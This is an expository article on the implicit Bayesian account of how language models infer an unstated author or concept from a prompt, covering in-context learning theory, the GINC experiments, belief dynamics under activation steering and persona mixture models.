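# How language models resolve prompts that leave the author unstated: the implicit Bayesian account

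## What it means for a text predictor to infer an unstated author

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The prompt often doesn't identify its author. The words "Coffee is one of the most popular drinks in the world, and" could open a journalist's article about bean prices, a student's essay or an advertisement for a roastery. The journalist might continue with "prices", the student with "it" and the advertiser with "ours". The model has to assign a probability to each of these words from a prompt that fits all three writers.

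On the implicit Bayesian account, the model infers who could have written the text so far, weighs these possible writers, and predicts the next word from the weighted set. The inference is "implicit" because nobody programmed it and the network contains no list of writers. If it happens at all, it arose as a by-product of training on prediction.

### How models predict and generate text

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, illustrate prediction with the words "So long and thanks for". In a vocabulary cut down to four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces a continuation. (Real models work with tokens, which are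 words or pieces of words, but the difference does not affect the argument.)

Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities from which the program draws the next word. The network produces a raw score for each word, and the program divides the scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. In the textbook example, lowering it to 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. At 0.1 the probability reaches 0.95, so the program almost always chooses the most likely word. At 10 the four words are almost equally likely. Temperature matters for any study of unstated authors because a low setting can make continuations look alike even when the model's own distribution is spread out.

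The probabilities come from training on a very large body of text, most of it from the web. At each position the model predicts the next word, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. The penalty, known as cross-entropy or log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that word. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for a probability of one quarter. The procedure then adjusts the network to lower the average penalty.

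Log loss is lowest on average when a model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Suppose a certain opening continues with "it" half the time and "ours" the other half. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 1 bit every time. A model that gives "it" 0.99 and "ours" 0.01 has almost no loss when the word is "it" and a loss of 6.6 bits when it is "ours", an average of about 3.3 bits. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) states the general result that, with enough representative data and complete training, the model's distribution approaches that of the human-written continuations in the corpus.

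That argument applies directly to base models, which developers train only to predict text. The assistants most people use run on post-trained models. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes post-training as a further phase in which developers adjust the network on dialogues between a user and an assistant, so that the assistant's replies fit the developers' preferences. Part of this phase still uses log loss, on a special corpus of instructions and good responses. Another part uses rewards, which raise the probability of preferred responses whether or not human writers often produce them. Post-training may therefore favor responses that depart from the frequencies in the model's original corpus.

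### The author as a latent variable

A latent variable is something that shaped a text without appearing in it, such as its topic, its genre or its author. The "author" can be a named person, a fictional character or, as in the coffee example, a type of writer. Bayesian inference about the author combines a prior, which is the probability of each author before any text arrives, with a likelihood, which is the probability that a given author would produce the prompt.

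Some invented numbers show how the two combine. Let half of all texts come from journalists, a quarter from students and a quarter from advertisers. The coffee sentence is a stock opening for an essay, so let a student be four times as likely as a journalist to write it, and an advertiser twice as likely. Bayes' rule gives the weight of each author after reading:

p(author | prompt) = p(prompt | author) × p(author) / p(prompt)

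The vertical bar means "given". The numerators are in the proportion 0.5 × 1 for the journalist, 0.25 × 4 for the student and 0.25 × 2 for the advertiser, or 0.5 to 1 to 0.5. Dividing them by p(prompt), their total, gives weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These weights are the author posterior.

The prediction then averages over the authors:

p(next word | prompt) = sum over authors of p(next word | author, prompt) × p(author | prompt)

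Statisticians call the result the posterior predictive. The table works it out for the coffee prompt, again with invented probabilities.

| Next word | Journalist (weight 0.25) | Student (weight 0.50) | Advertiser (weight 0.25) | Posterior predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| prices | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| ours | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| all other words | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

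The student is the modal author, the one with the highest weight. A predictor that used only the modal author would give "it" a probability of 0.60 and would never produce "ours". The posterior predictive gives "ours" a probability of 0.10 because it is a mixture, a distribution that combines the predictions of several possible authors according to their weights.

A mixture of writers is easy to confuse with a single writer of averaged traits, and only the words after the first can distinguish them. Suppose the first word drawn is "ours". In the example, only the advertiser writes that word, so the posterior puts all its weight on the advertiser, and the text continues as advertising. If the word drawn were "prices", the journalist's weight would rise to 0.83. A predictor that kept the old weights after "ours" would still give the student half the weight in predicting the next word, and its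 text would shift between advertisement and essay.

A sampled continuation can therefore commit to one writer within a word or two, meaning that nearly all the weight then lies on that writer, even though the distribution at the prompt is spread over many. A consistent voice in one continuation thus shows very little about how many voices were available.

The averaging formula follows from the rules of probability for any collection of texts by different authors. Kang and colleagues write it as an integral because their latent variable includes a speaker's emotions, beliefs and goals. In principle, an enormous table of word frequencies would give the same predictions without representing an author anywhere. The substantive claim is that a trained network reaches its predictions through something that functions as the posterior over authors.

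### Entropy as a measure of spread

Entropy expresses in one number how spread out a distribution is:

H = − sum over authors of p(author) × log₂ p(author)

The entropy over possible authors is measured in bits. It is 0 bits if one author has all the weight. Four equally likely authors give 2 bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to single out one of them.

In the coffee example, the prior over authors has weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, so its entropy is 1.5 bits. The posterior has the same entropy, even though the prompt made the student the most likely author instead of the journalist. Evidence about an author lowers entropy on average, but a particular prompt may not.

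The entropy of the author is also different from the entropy of the next word. After "The capital of France is", journalists, students and advertisers would nearly all write "Paris", so the next word is close to certain even though the author is unknown. Conversely, even when the author is known to be a particular novelist, there may be hundreds of plausible next words.

### Where the author reading came from

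The idea took its present form in two texts from 2022. The earlier is *Simulators*, a long Alignment Forum post by a writer who uses the name janus. The blog Astral Codex Ten dates it to September 2022, just before ChatGPT. janus argued against treating models such as GPT-3 as agents with goals of their own, and described the training objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution". janus calls a network that meets this objective a simulator and compares it to a set of physical laws. The characters in its text are simulacra, comparable to the things that move under those laws. The same simulator can produce characters with opposite goals. janus's latent variable covers more than authors, since a simulator can also produce processes that involve no agent. Because the argument is based on what the objective favours, it applies to a real network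 only to the extent that training has succeeded.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) describes a population of agents, each with beliefs and desires, who form intentions to communicate and turn them into text. The model receives only the text. To continue a sentence whose writer holds that rutabagas are sentient, a good predictor needs some estimate of what else such a person would believe, even if the belief is rare in the corpus. Andreas adds that a model "does not begin with a commitment to any specific set of beliefs" and that constraints on the author accumulate as the text grows.

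Andreas tested the idea on an artificial encyclopedia. One third of its authors believed a set of propositions A, one third believed a different set B, and one third believed everything in both, contradictions included. Each article listed ten propositions that its single author believed. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without authorship labels. Of the articles the network then generated, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed both sets. A linear classifier applied to the network's internal state at the fifth token predicted the type of author correctly in 98% of new articles.

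That figure is about as high as possible. If A and B are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, the only unavoidable error comes from an author of the third type whose first five propositions all happen to fall in the same set. This happens in one in sixteen of the third type's articles, so an ideal Bayesian reader would be right 97.9% of the time. The internal state seems to have held nearly all the available information about the author. It also affected the output. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A articles, the network wrote A-type text 89% of the time.

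Inferring which of three sharply defined types of author wrote a text is much easier than inferring the author of a text from the web. For large models, Andreas relied on existing work, including a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans that uses questions whose most common answer online is wrong. A standard prompt produced truthful answers about 38% of the time. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and one filled with conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%, although neither prompt contained information about the questions. Cues about the writer clearly changed the predictions, as the formula requires. The result does not show how a model distributes probability among possible authors when such cues are missing, and Andreas claimed only that current models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of an author.

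### What divides researchers

Researchers still disagree about whether the behaviour is Bayesian; if it is, whether an uninformative prompt leaves a mixture of possible authors or the single most likely one; and how one could tell.

Much of the debate over whether this behaviour is Bayesian grew out of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in their survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*, credit Xie and colleagues with the first account of this ability as implicit Bayesian inference. The survey also covers accounts based on mechanisms, including circuits that find and copy earlier patterns and internal procedures that resemble regression or gradient descent. These accounts can be compatible with the Bayesian one, because Bayes' rule specifies what the predictions should be, and many mechanisms could produce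 them, exactly or roughly. In one experiment described in the survey, for example, networks trained on simple random sequences learned copying circuits whose predictions came close to the Bayesian optimum. The disagreement is over how far the predictions of large models depart from Bayes' rule, and whether the departures are small enough for the Bayesian description to be useful.

People who accept that description can still disagree about underspecified prompts, those compatible with many authors. Kang and colleagues expect a broad mixture from a base model, because the context usually constrains the speaker only weakly. The opposing view is that the model has one default writer, like the familiar assistant character in post-trained models. Bayes' rule is compatible with both views. If a prompt is equally likely under every author, the posterior equals the prior, so the result depends on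 the prior. Four equally probable authors would leave 2 bits of entropy. A prior with 0.97 on one author and 0.01 on each of three others would leave about 0.24 bits, and the model would appear to have a default writer while still following Bayes' rule.

These cases are hard to tell apart because a model outputs probabilities for words, not authors. Andreas could check the encyclopedia network against known labels because the experiment had defined the authors in advance. Web text has no agreed list of authors, and the entropy depends on how finely one divides them. Splitting "journalist" into sports reporters and political reporters can raise the entropy without any change in the model. A researcher can sample many continuations and classify their apparent writers, but the result depends on the sampling temperature and the classifier. Another method is to look for traces of an author in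 the network's internal state, though this may pick up information that the model never uses in its predictions.

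## The theory that in-context behaviour is inference over latent concepts

In-context learning is the best-studied case of a language model acting on something its prompt leaves unstated. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt does not state that the task is to name a nationality, and OpenAI did not train GPT-3 specifically to learn from examples. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed that the model infers the unstated task the same way it infers the unstated subject of an ordinary document. They call this latent variable a concept, and they proved for a simplified language when the inference succeeds.

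### Documents with a hidden concept

Hidden Markov models generate the simplified language. Each model moves through a series of hidden states, each of which emits a token, and the next state depends only on the current one. In a short biography, the states might be "name", "nationality" and "occupation", and a table of transition probabilities makes nationality likely to follow name. Xie and colleagues treat this table as the concept. To produce a document, they draw one concept from a prior and run the hidden Markov model with it for the whole document.

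The concept stays the same throughout a document, so early text helps predict later text. Suppose that half of all documents are biographies, where a nationality always follows a name, and half are match reports, where a score always follows a name. A predictor that uses only the previous word must give each possibility a probability of one half, so its log loss is 1 bit at every name. If a predictor instead infers the type of document from earlier text, it loses 1 bit at the first name and nothing afterwards, a difference of 49 bits over a document with fifty names. Training therefore favours networks that infer the concept, even though nobody labels the documents.

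The prediction is again a posterior predictive, with concepts in place of authors. Xie and colleagues assume that the trained model matches the training distribution exactly, so their theorems cover what the distribution implies but not how a network would compute the prediction.

### Why a prompt of examples is a difficult case

Prompts for in-context learning differ from training documents. In the theory, a prompt contains n examples separated by a delimiter, such as a line break. Each example is k tokens long, and its last token is the answer. All the examples share one concept, but each starts from a new hidden state. A biography would normally continue from "German" to "physicist", whereas the prompt jumps from "German" to a line break and "Mahatma Gandhi". Such jumps are improbable under every concept, including the correct one, but a wrong concept may make them slightly less improbable,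 so each jump can be evidence for the wrong concept.

To find out whether the correct concept wins anyway, Xie and colleagues compare it with each rival. Let θ* be the concept behind the prompt and θ a rival. The average log-likelihood ratio per example is

r = (1/n) log [ p(prompt | θ) / p(prompt | θ*) ]

and the weight of the rival relative to θ* is the ratio of their priors multiplied by exp(n × r). If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. At r = −0.5, twenty examples multiply it by about 0.00005. This happens if the following condition holds:

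KL₁ + KL₂ + … + KLₖ > ε_start + ε_delim

The terms on the left are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how much evidence a token at each position in an example gives, on average, for the correct concept over the rival. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence that the joins between examples can add. ε_start covers the restart from an unusual hidden state, and ε_delim covers the delimiter, which is more misleading if it is much more typical of some concepts than of others.

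If the condition holds for every rival, the posterior concentrates on the correct concept as the number of examples grows, and the model's top answer becomes the best possible one. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet, because they add evidence while the amount a join can subtract stays the same. If each token contributes 0.3 and the joins can subtract up to 2, an example of five tokens contributes 1.5, which is too little for the guarantee, while an example of ten contributes 3. The inputs add evidence as well as the answers, since "Albert Einstein was" suggests a biography before "German" appears.

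Some concepts are too similar to meet the condition, so the posterior may remain spread over several of them however many examples the prompt contains. Xie and colleagues prove that this adds only limited error, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also make similar predictions. Under either of two additional assumptions, the remaining excess error falls roughly in proportion to 1/k.

Good predictions likewise do not show that the posterior has settled on one of several similar authors. The theorems also concern only the model's top answer, while a dispute over whether a model keeps a mixture of authors concerns the whole distribution, including continuations that rarely rank first.

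### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset). It has five equally common concepts and 1,000 training documents of 10,240 tokens each. The hidden state has two parts, an entity (such as a person) and a property (such as nationality), with ten possible values for each. A table shared by all concepts gives the token for each pair of entity and property. The entity stays the same from one token to the next with probability at least 0.9, while the property changes quickly, in an order that depends on the concept.

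The test prompts contained between 0 and 64 examples, each 3, 5, 8 or 10 tokens long, with 2,500 prompts for each combination. The correct answer was always the most probable token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect predictor would score 100%. Xie and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and an LSTM, an older type that processes text one token at a time. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. The table gives average results over five training runs for prompts with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

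| Network | Validation loss (50-token vocabulary) | Accuracy, 50 tokens | Accuracy, 100 tokens | Accuracy, 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Three changes to the set-up removed the effect. When the training data came from a single concept, additional examples in the prompt no longer helped. Training on random transitions, which exposed the network to every possible pair of neighbouring tokens, also failed. The effect therefore depended on the mixture of concepts and not on variety alone. A network trained on the normal data could not handle prompts from five new concepts. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*,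 call the ability in Xie and colleagues' theory "skill recognition", in which the model selects something it has already learned. They distinguish it from "skill learning", in which the model learns something new from the prompt.

Other results fit the theory less well. With the smallest vocabulary, the LSTM had a slightly higher loss than the larger transformers but was 11 to 15 percentage points more accurate. If every network had matched the training distribution exactly, they would have been equally accurate. They probably differed because prompts of joined examples are very rare in training, so average loss on ordinary documents is a poor guide to behaviour on them. The same problem could affect any short or unusual prompt given to a large model.

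Rearranging the same four examples also changed the smallest transformer's accuracy by 10–40%. A predictor that treated the examples as independent evidence would give the same answer in any order. In a hidden Markov model, neighbouring examples affect each other, so exact inference could produce some variation, but the theory does not predict how much. In a version of GINC with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unnatural joins between examples interfered with the model's predictions until the prompt contained enough examples.

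A small check on a real model, GPT-3, used LAMBADA, a test in which the model completes a passage. GPT-3 scored 69.8% with five short examples and 70.7% with five examples about twice as long. Repeating the five short examples to make the prompt about as long as the second one gave 69.6%, while ten different short examples gave 71.4%. This pattern fits the idea that new information helps and length alone does not, but the differences are under two percentage points.

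*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) used GINC to test whether the shape of the learning curve reveals the prior. The paper gives a formula for how the probability of the correct answer should rise with the number of examples if a model follows Bayes' rule. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve and used to predict the rest, the formula had an average error of about 4.9% of the mean value, compared with 6.2% for a power law and 8.1% for a logistic curve. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal across the five concepts, which matches how the data was generated. But when fitted to whole curves, all the formulas did about equally well, with the logistic curve slightly ahead. A close fit to a complete learning curve is therefore weak evidence for Bayesian inference in particular.

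Arora and colleagues then trained the networks further on text from only one of the five concepts. After enough of this training, the fitted prior shifted abruptly to that concept, and larger networks needed more training before the shift occurred. Training on a single kind of text can thus narrow a broad prior.

### Jiang's account of ambiguity

*A Latent Space Theory for Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Jiang, 2023) starts from communication instead of hidden Markov models. A speaker has an intention, drawn from a prior, and produces a message to express it. A message is unambiguous if it identifies the intention with certainty. It is ε-ambiguous if the posterior probability of the actual intention is at least 1 − ε. Jiang regards computer programs as unambiguous, since a given program performs one particular computation, and natural language as slightly ambiguous.

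For a model that has learned the true distribution of text, Jiang shows that ambiguity limits the error:

| p(reply | message) − p(reply | message, actual intention) | ≤ ε

The model's prediction is a weighted average in which the actual intention has a weight of at least 1 − ε and the others share the rest. Since every probability lies between 0 and 1, the other intentions can move the prediction by at most ε.

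Jiang argues that ε must be small for any meaningful message, because language would otherwise be useless for communication. This is plausible for intentions but not for authors. The earlier coffee sentence is clear, yet it gives the advertiser a weight of only 0.25. If an advertiser wrote it, ε is 0.75, and the bound barely constrains the model's prediction. The actual gap for the word "ours" was 0.30 (0.40 for the advertiser and 0.10 for the model). Jiang's bound is least informative for underspecified prompts.

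Jiang also derives that ambiguity falls quickly as messages with the same intention accumulate, because two messages with ambiguities ε₁ and ε₂ have a combined ambiguity of ε₁ × ε₂. This approximation requires small values of ε and a fairly even prior. If two authors are equally common and equally likely to write each of two sentences, the odds between them remain even after one sentence or both, but the product rule would give the wrong author a weight of one quarter. Additional text narrows the set of authors only if it contains evidence that distinguishes them.

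To test the theory, Jiang built artificial languages with six intentions and an alphabet of 18 letters. In the unambiguous version, each intention used three letters of its own. In the ambiguous versions, each intention also had a small chance of using the other letters. A three-layer network with about 21 million parameters came close to the true distributions. Its predictions were further from the correct intention's distribution in the more ambiguous languages, but the gap narrowed as Jiang added messages with the same intention to the prompt. As in GINC, the possible intentions were few and sharply defined.

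Jiang's treatment of instructions also implies that a precisely worded request can leave open the character of the person answering it. Even if an instruction has a single clear meaning, people may reply to it with different intentions, and the model's responses are then a mixture over those intentions.

### Belief curves in large models

Researchers cannot look up the true concepts in a model trained on the web, but they can give it evidence in controlled amounts and observe how its probabilities change. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) did this with coin flips. The researchers showed OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models sequences such as "heads, tails, tails" repeated many times. In one task the model judged whether a random process had produced the sequence. In another it continued the sequence, and the researchers measured the probability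 it gave to continuations that kept the pattern. For a three-flip pattern, only 3 of the 64 possible six-flip continuations do this.

With few flips, the judging model rated the sequence as very likely random. Past a threshold that differed between patterns, it quickly switched to rating the sequence as very likely non-random. One of the models that continued sequences changed similarly sharply, from random-looking output to almost perfect repetition. In its random-looking output, GPT-3.5 produced fewer long runs of heads or tails than a fair coin would, as people do when they invent coin flips.

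Bigelow and colleagues interpreted the sharp switch as model selection, in which a model uses only the most probable hypothesis, rather than model averaging, in which every hypothesis contributes according to its probability. When a prompt leaves the author unstated, a model doing selection would follow the most probable author, while one doing averaging would keep a mixture of possible authors.

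A sharp switch is consistent with both averaging over hypotheses and selecting one. For an exact Bayesian predictor with two hypotheses, a fair coin and a fixed repeating pattern, every flip that fits the pattern doubles the odds in its favour. Raising the pattern's weight from 10% to 90% requires an 81-fold increase in the odds, which takes between six and seven flips, so a predictor that averages would also produce a steep S-shaped curve. Distinguishing the two requires precise measurements near the crossing point, where an averaging predictor still gives noticeable probability to both kinds of continuation.

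*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026), a later study by many of the same researchers, treats the S-shaped curve as the ordinary result of accumulating evidence. Its concepts were personas, which are much closer to authors. Each prompt contained up to 128 yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say a given statement, with answers from a consistent persona. Three personas were psychopathic, Machiavellian and narcissistic; two others held that morality is baseless or that life has no meaning. The main model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model from Meta.

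The study combined these examples with activation steering, a method that changes a model's internal state directly. The researchers subtracted the average internal state for answers that did not fit the persona from the average for answers that did. Adding a multiple of the resulting vector while the model runs makes persona-like answers more or less likely. The researchers modelled both influences with one equation:

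log odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

The odds are the probability of the persona relative to that of everything else. The prior is b, N is the number of examples, and γ sets how much evidence they provide. The steering strength is m, and a measures its effect. On this view, steering changes the prior, because it shifts the log odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. The exponent makes each additional example count for less. If α were 0, every example would count fully.

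To illustrate the equation with invented numbers, let b be −4, γ be 1 and α be 0.5, and let steering add 2 to the log odds.

| Examples in the prompt | Probability of the persona, no steering | Probability of the persona, with steering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 36 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Without steering, the persona becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. Steering that shifts the log odds halfway to zero cuts this to 4.

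Bigelow and colleagues derived three predictions from the equation. The probability of persona-like answers should follow one S-shaped curve as examples accumulate and another as steering increases. The effects of examples and steering should add up in log odds, so the crossing point can be calculated for any steering strength. To test the predictions, they fitted the four constants to part of the data and predicted the results for steering strengths they had left out. Averaged over the five personas, the correlation between predicted and observed probabilities was 0.98. For the crossing points it was 0.97.

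The results were similar for other post-trained models. The correlation for probabilities was 0.98 for Qwen-2.5-7B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.87 for traits the model displayed before seeing any examples, and 0.96 in a task where the model had to learn scrambled labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences.

This is the most direct evidence in this line of work that a Bayesian description can predict the behaviour of large models. It supports the additive structure better than it supports Bayes' rule itself. An equation with four adjustable constants can fit many smooth curves that rise from near 0 to near 1. This equation also includes a discount on evidence, which the researchers added because earlier work had found it in real models. An exact Bayesian learner with the study's assumptions about evidence would need no discount. *From Prompts to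 Posteriors* (2026) reports more directly that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs in context.

The equation also holds only over a limited range. With very strong steering, answers fell back to chance, and in one small model, phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. The equation fits averages over many prompts better than individual responses, so it may miss what happens in a single conversation. Its constants also come from post-trained models, whose priors may be very different from those of their base models. Arora and colleagues fitted their own formula to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made the behaviour harder to bring out with examples.

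### From concepts to authors

The personas in the steering study are a kind of author, but the model only had to weigh one persona against all the alternatives, and the prompt supplied dozens of answers in that persona's voice. A prompt that leaves its author unstated gives the model much less evidence for choosing among many more possible authors. Applying the theory to authors requires considering how long the same author continues in a text, how quickly the text reveals who that author is, and how authors differ.

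Like the concepts of Xie and colleagues, authors usually persist through a document. A writer's nationality, education and opinions do not change between paragraphs, so a predictor that infers them early can use them until the end. But many documents have several voices. In an interview, a forum thread or a novel with dialogue, the speaker behaves more like the entity in GINC, which tends to stay the same but can change at any token. A good predictor then has to keep some probability on other speakers for the next sentence, even after a long passage in one voice.

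Evidence about an author also arrives continuously. Spelling, vocabulary, sentence length and choice of detail can all help to identify a writer, and ordinary prose has no artificial joins to mislead the predictor. If each sentence doubles the odds of the actual writer against a rival, ten sentences turn even odds into about 1,000 to 1, but an opening of half a sentence may leave the odds almost unchanged. The theorems of Xie and colleagues describe what happens as the evidence grows without limit. An underspecified prompt supplies little evidence, so predictions depend mostly on the prior. That prior was known in GINC, which had five equally likely concepts (2.3 bits of entropy before any text), but it is not known for a model trained on the web.

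The biggest difference is that authors vary in many ways at once. Twenty traits with two values each allow more than a million combinations, and no corpus could contain enough text from every one. A model that could only choose among writers in its training data would fail on most new ones, as the GINC network failed on new concepts. To handle new writers, a model would have to infer traits separately and combine them. Xie and colleagues suggest a step in this direction, which is to split a concept into meaning and grammar so that a model could handle unfamiliar pairings of the two.

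In *Stories in Space* (2026), Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues offer some evidence that models track several properties of a text together. After each sentence of a story, they asked a language model to rate the story's happiness, sadness, anger, surprise, fear and disgust from 0 to 10. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and linear functions of the model's internal state predicted them. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close in the internal state, with a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of distances. Changing the internal state shifted the ratings in predictable ways. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also traces posterior beliefs inside base models, but only for numerical data.

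These emotions are properties of a story rather than its writer, and the method would need changes to measure a posterior over authors. Bigelow and colleagues recorded the model's average rating for each emotion. An average of 5 could mean that the model puts most of its weight near 5, or that it puts half on 0 and half on 10. An average rating of an author's traits would likewise fail to distinguish one writer with moderate traits from a mixture of two opposite writers.

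Their framework also represents belief about each dimension separately, but the traits of real writers are often linked. Suppose that, given a prompt, a model assigns a 50% probability to the writer being a doctor and 50% to the writer using medical jargon. The uncertainty about the two traits together would be 2 bits if they were independent, but 1 bit if all doctors and no one else used jargon, even though the probability of each trait is the same in both cases.

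## The case for a broad mixture of writers

The training objective favors a broad mixture. A base model's log loss is lowest when its predictions weight every writer who could have produced the prompt by how probable that writer is. A model that follows only the most probable writer has a higher loss, because other people wrote some of the texts that begin the same way.

In an invented example, Anna, Ben and Carla write an unsigned club newsletter. Anna writes 50% of the issues, Ben 30% and Carla 20%. Every sentence opens with "We" or "Today", and only this choice gives evidence about the writer. Anna opens with "We" with probability 0.2, Ben with probability 0.5 and Carla with probability 0.9, regardless of the earlier sentences. The prompt is the heading "Newsletter", which gives no evidence about the author because all three use it. The weights on the writers therefore stay at 0.5, 0.3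 and 0.2, with an entropy of 1.49 bits. The mixture gives "We" a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.43.

### Why log loss rewards the mixture

Let p(w) be the proportion of training texts in which the word w follows the prompt, and q(w) the probability the model gives it. The average loss has two parts:

average loss = − sum over words of p(w) × log₂ q(w) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p) is the entropy of the next word, which no choice of q can reduce. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ q) is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise, so the best prediction is p. Since three people wrote the newsletters, p is the posterior predictive, the average of their habits weighted by their shares.

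| Predictor | Probability of "We" | Average loss on the first word |
|---|---|---|
| Knows who the author is | 0.2, 0.5 or 0.9 | 0.755 bits |
| Mixture | 0.43 | 0.986 bits |
| Modal writer (Anna) | 0.20 | 1.182 bits |

Predicting as Anna gives an average log loss 0.196 bits higher than predicting with the mixture. The mixture's loss is 0.231 bits higher than that of a predictor that knows the author. *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Epistemic Uncertainty in Bayesian Meta-learning* (2021) proves that, under log loss, the extra loss from not knowing a latent variable always equals a mutual information. Here, that is the average amount of information the next word gives about the author. If all three writers used "We" equally often, the word would give no information about the author, and knowing the author would not help to predict it.

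The same result holds for whole texts, as Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, show. Their training process draws a source at random, draws a text from that source, and scores the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the text. Averaged over all sources, the loss is lowest when the model gives each text its overall probability:

p(text) = sum over authors of p(author) × p(text | author)

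Conditioning this mixture on the words so far gives the posterior predictive. Ortega and colleagues point out that the formula describes an adaptive predictor rather than a fixed average of the three writers, because each new word changes the weights. The network's parameters stay fixed. According to *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), the adaptation happens entirely in the activations, the temporary values a network computes as it processes text, and a network trained this way can be nearly indistinguishable from an explicit Bayesian predictor.

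The mixture's advantage grows with the length of the text. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) shows that, over any text, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of a given source by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is the source's prior weight. Carla's prior weight is 0.2, so the bound for her issues is 2.32 bits, however long the issue. A predictor that always writes as Anna loses an average of 1.65 extra bits on each sentence Carla writes, or 165 bits over a hundred sentences.

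A predictor could instead choose the most probable writer again after every sentence. This would avoid most of that loss, but the predictor would still lose 0.196 bits on the first opening and an average of 0.220 bits on the second. The second figure is higher because an opening "We" makes Carla the most probable writer with only 42% of the weight, and the predictor then predicts as if she had all of it.

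Training favors a mixture much less strongly when one writer dominates. With weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01, predicting as Anna adds less than 0.001 bits to the expected loss on the first word. Training could easily leave an error that small uncorrected, so the argument is strongest for prompts that many different people write.

The derivation also assumes that the model learns the underlying frequencies, but real training uses a finite corpus. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) states that, in this case, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the proportions in its training sequences, provided the network can represent them. A model that did this exactly would predict only one continuation, by one author, for a prompt that occurs once in the corpus. Whether a model predicts a broad mixture of writers for an unfamiliar prompt therefore depends on how the network generalises from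 similar texts, which log loss alone does not determine.

### Base models as persona mixture models

Kang and colleagues apply this reasoning to conversation. For an utterance u that follows a dialogue c, they write

p*(u | c) = ∫ p*(u | c, z) p*(z | c) dz

where p* is the true distribution of what people say and the author z is a speaker in a particular state. One can read the integral as a procedure with two steps: draw a speaker from those the dialogue allows, then draw an utterance from that speaker. Kang and colleagues call a well-calibrated model of this distribution a persona mixture model, and regard base models as the current realisation of it. In an earlier dissertation, Kang (2026), in *User Simulation via Language Models*, used the name "Human–Language Mixture Models" and described base models as having absorbed a "mixture of voices" from hundreds of millions of authors.

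A trained network approximates p* if it matches its corpus and the corpus matches the population of speakers. Training improves only the first match. It minimises the divergence from the corpus distribution to the model's, which averages over what people wrote. Training therefore penalises a model heavily for giving almost no probability to something people write, and much less for giving some probability to things they rarely write. For this reason, Kang and colleagues expect base models to cover the range of plausible speakers.

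The second approximation is less secure because a corpus weights writers by how much text they produce rather than counting each person equally. Anna is one of three writers but has half the weight because she writes half the issues. A base model trained on the web would likewise give prolific writers more weight than their share of the population, so the mixture could be broad without being representative.

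The framework also explains why two continuations of the same short description may give the speaker different hometowns or incompatible opinions. A description such as an age and an occupation fits many people, and each run picks out a different subset of them, so Kang and colleagues do not count the inconsistency as an error. A researcher who wants the same person throughout has to add the generated details to the prompt, or start with a life story long enough to fit roughly one individual.

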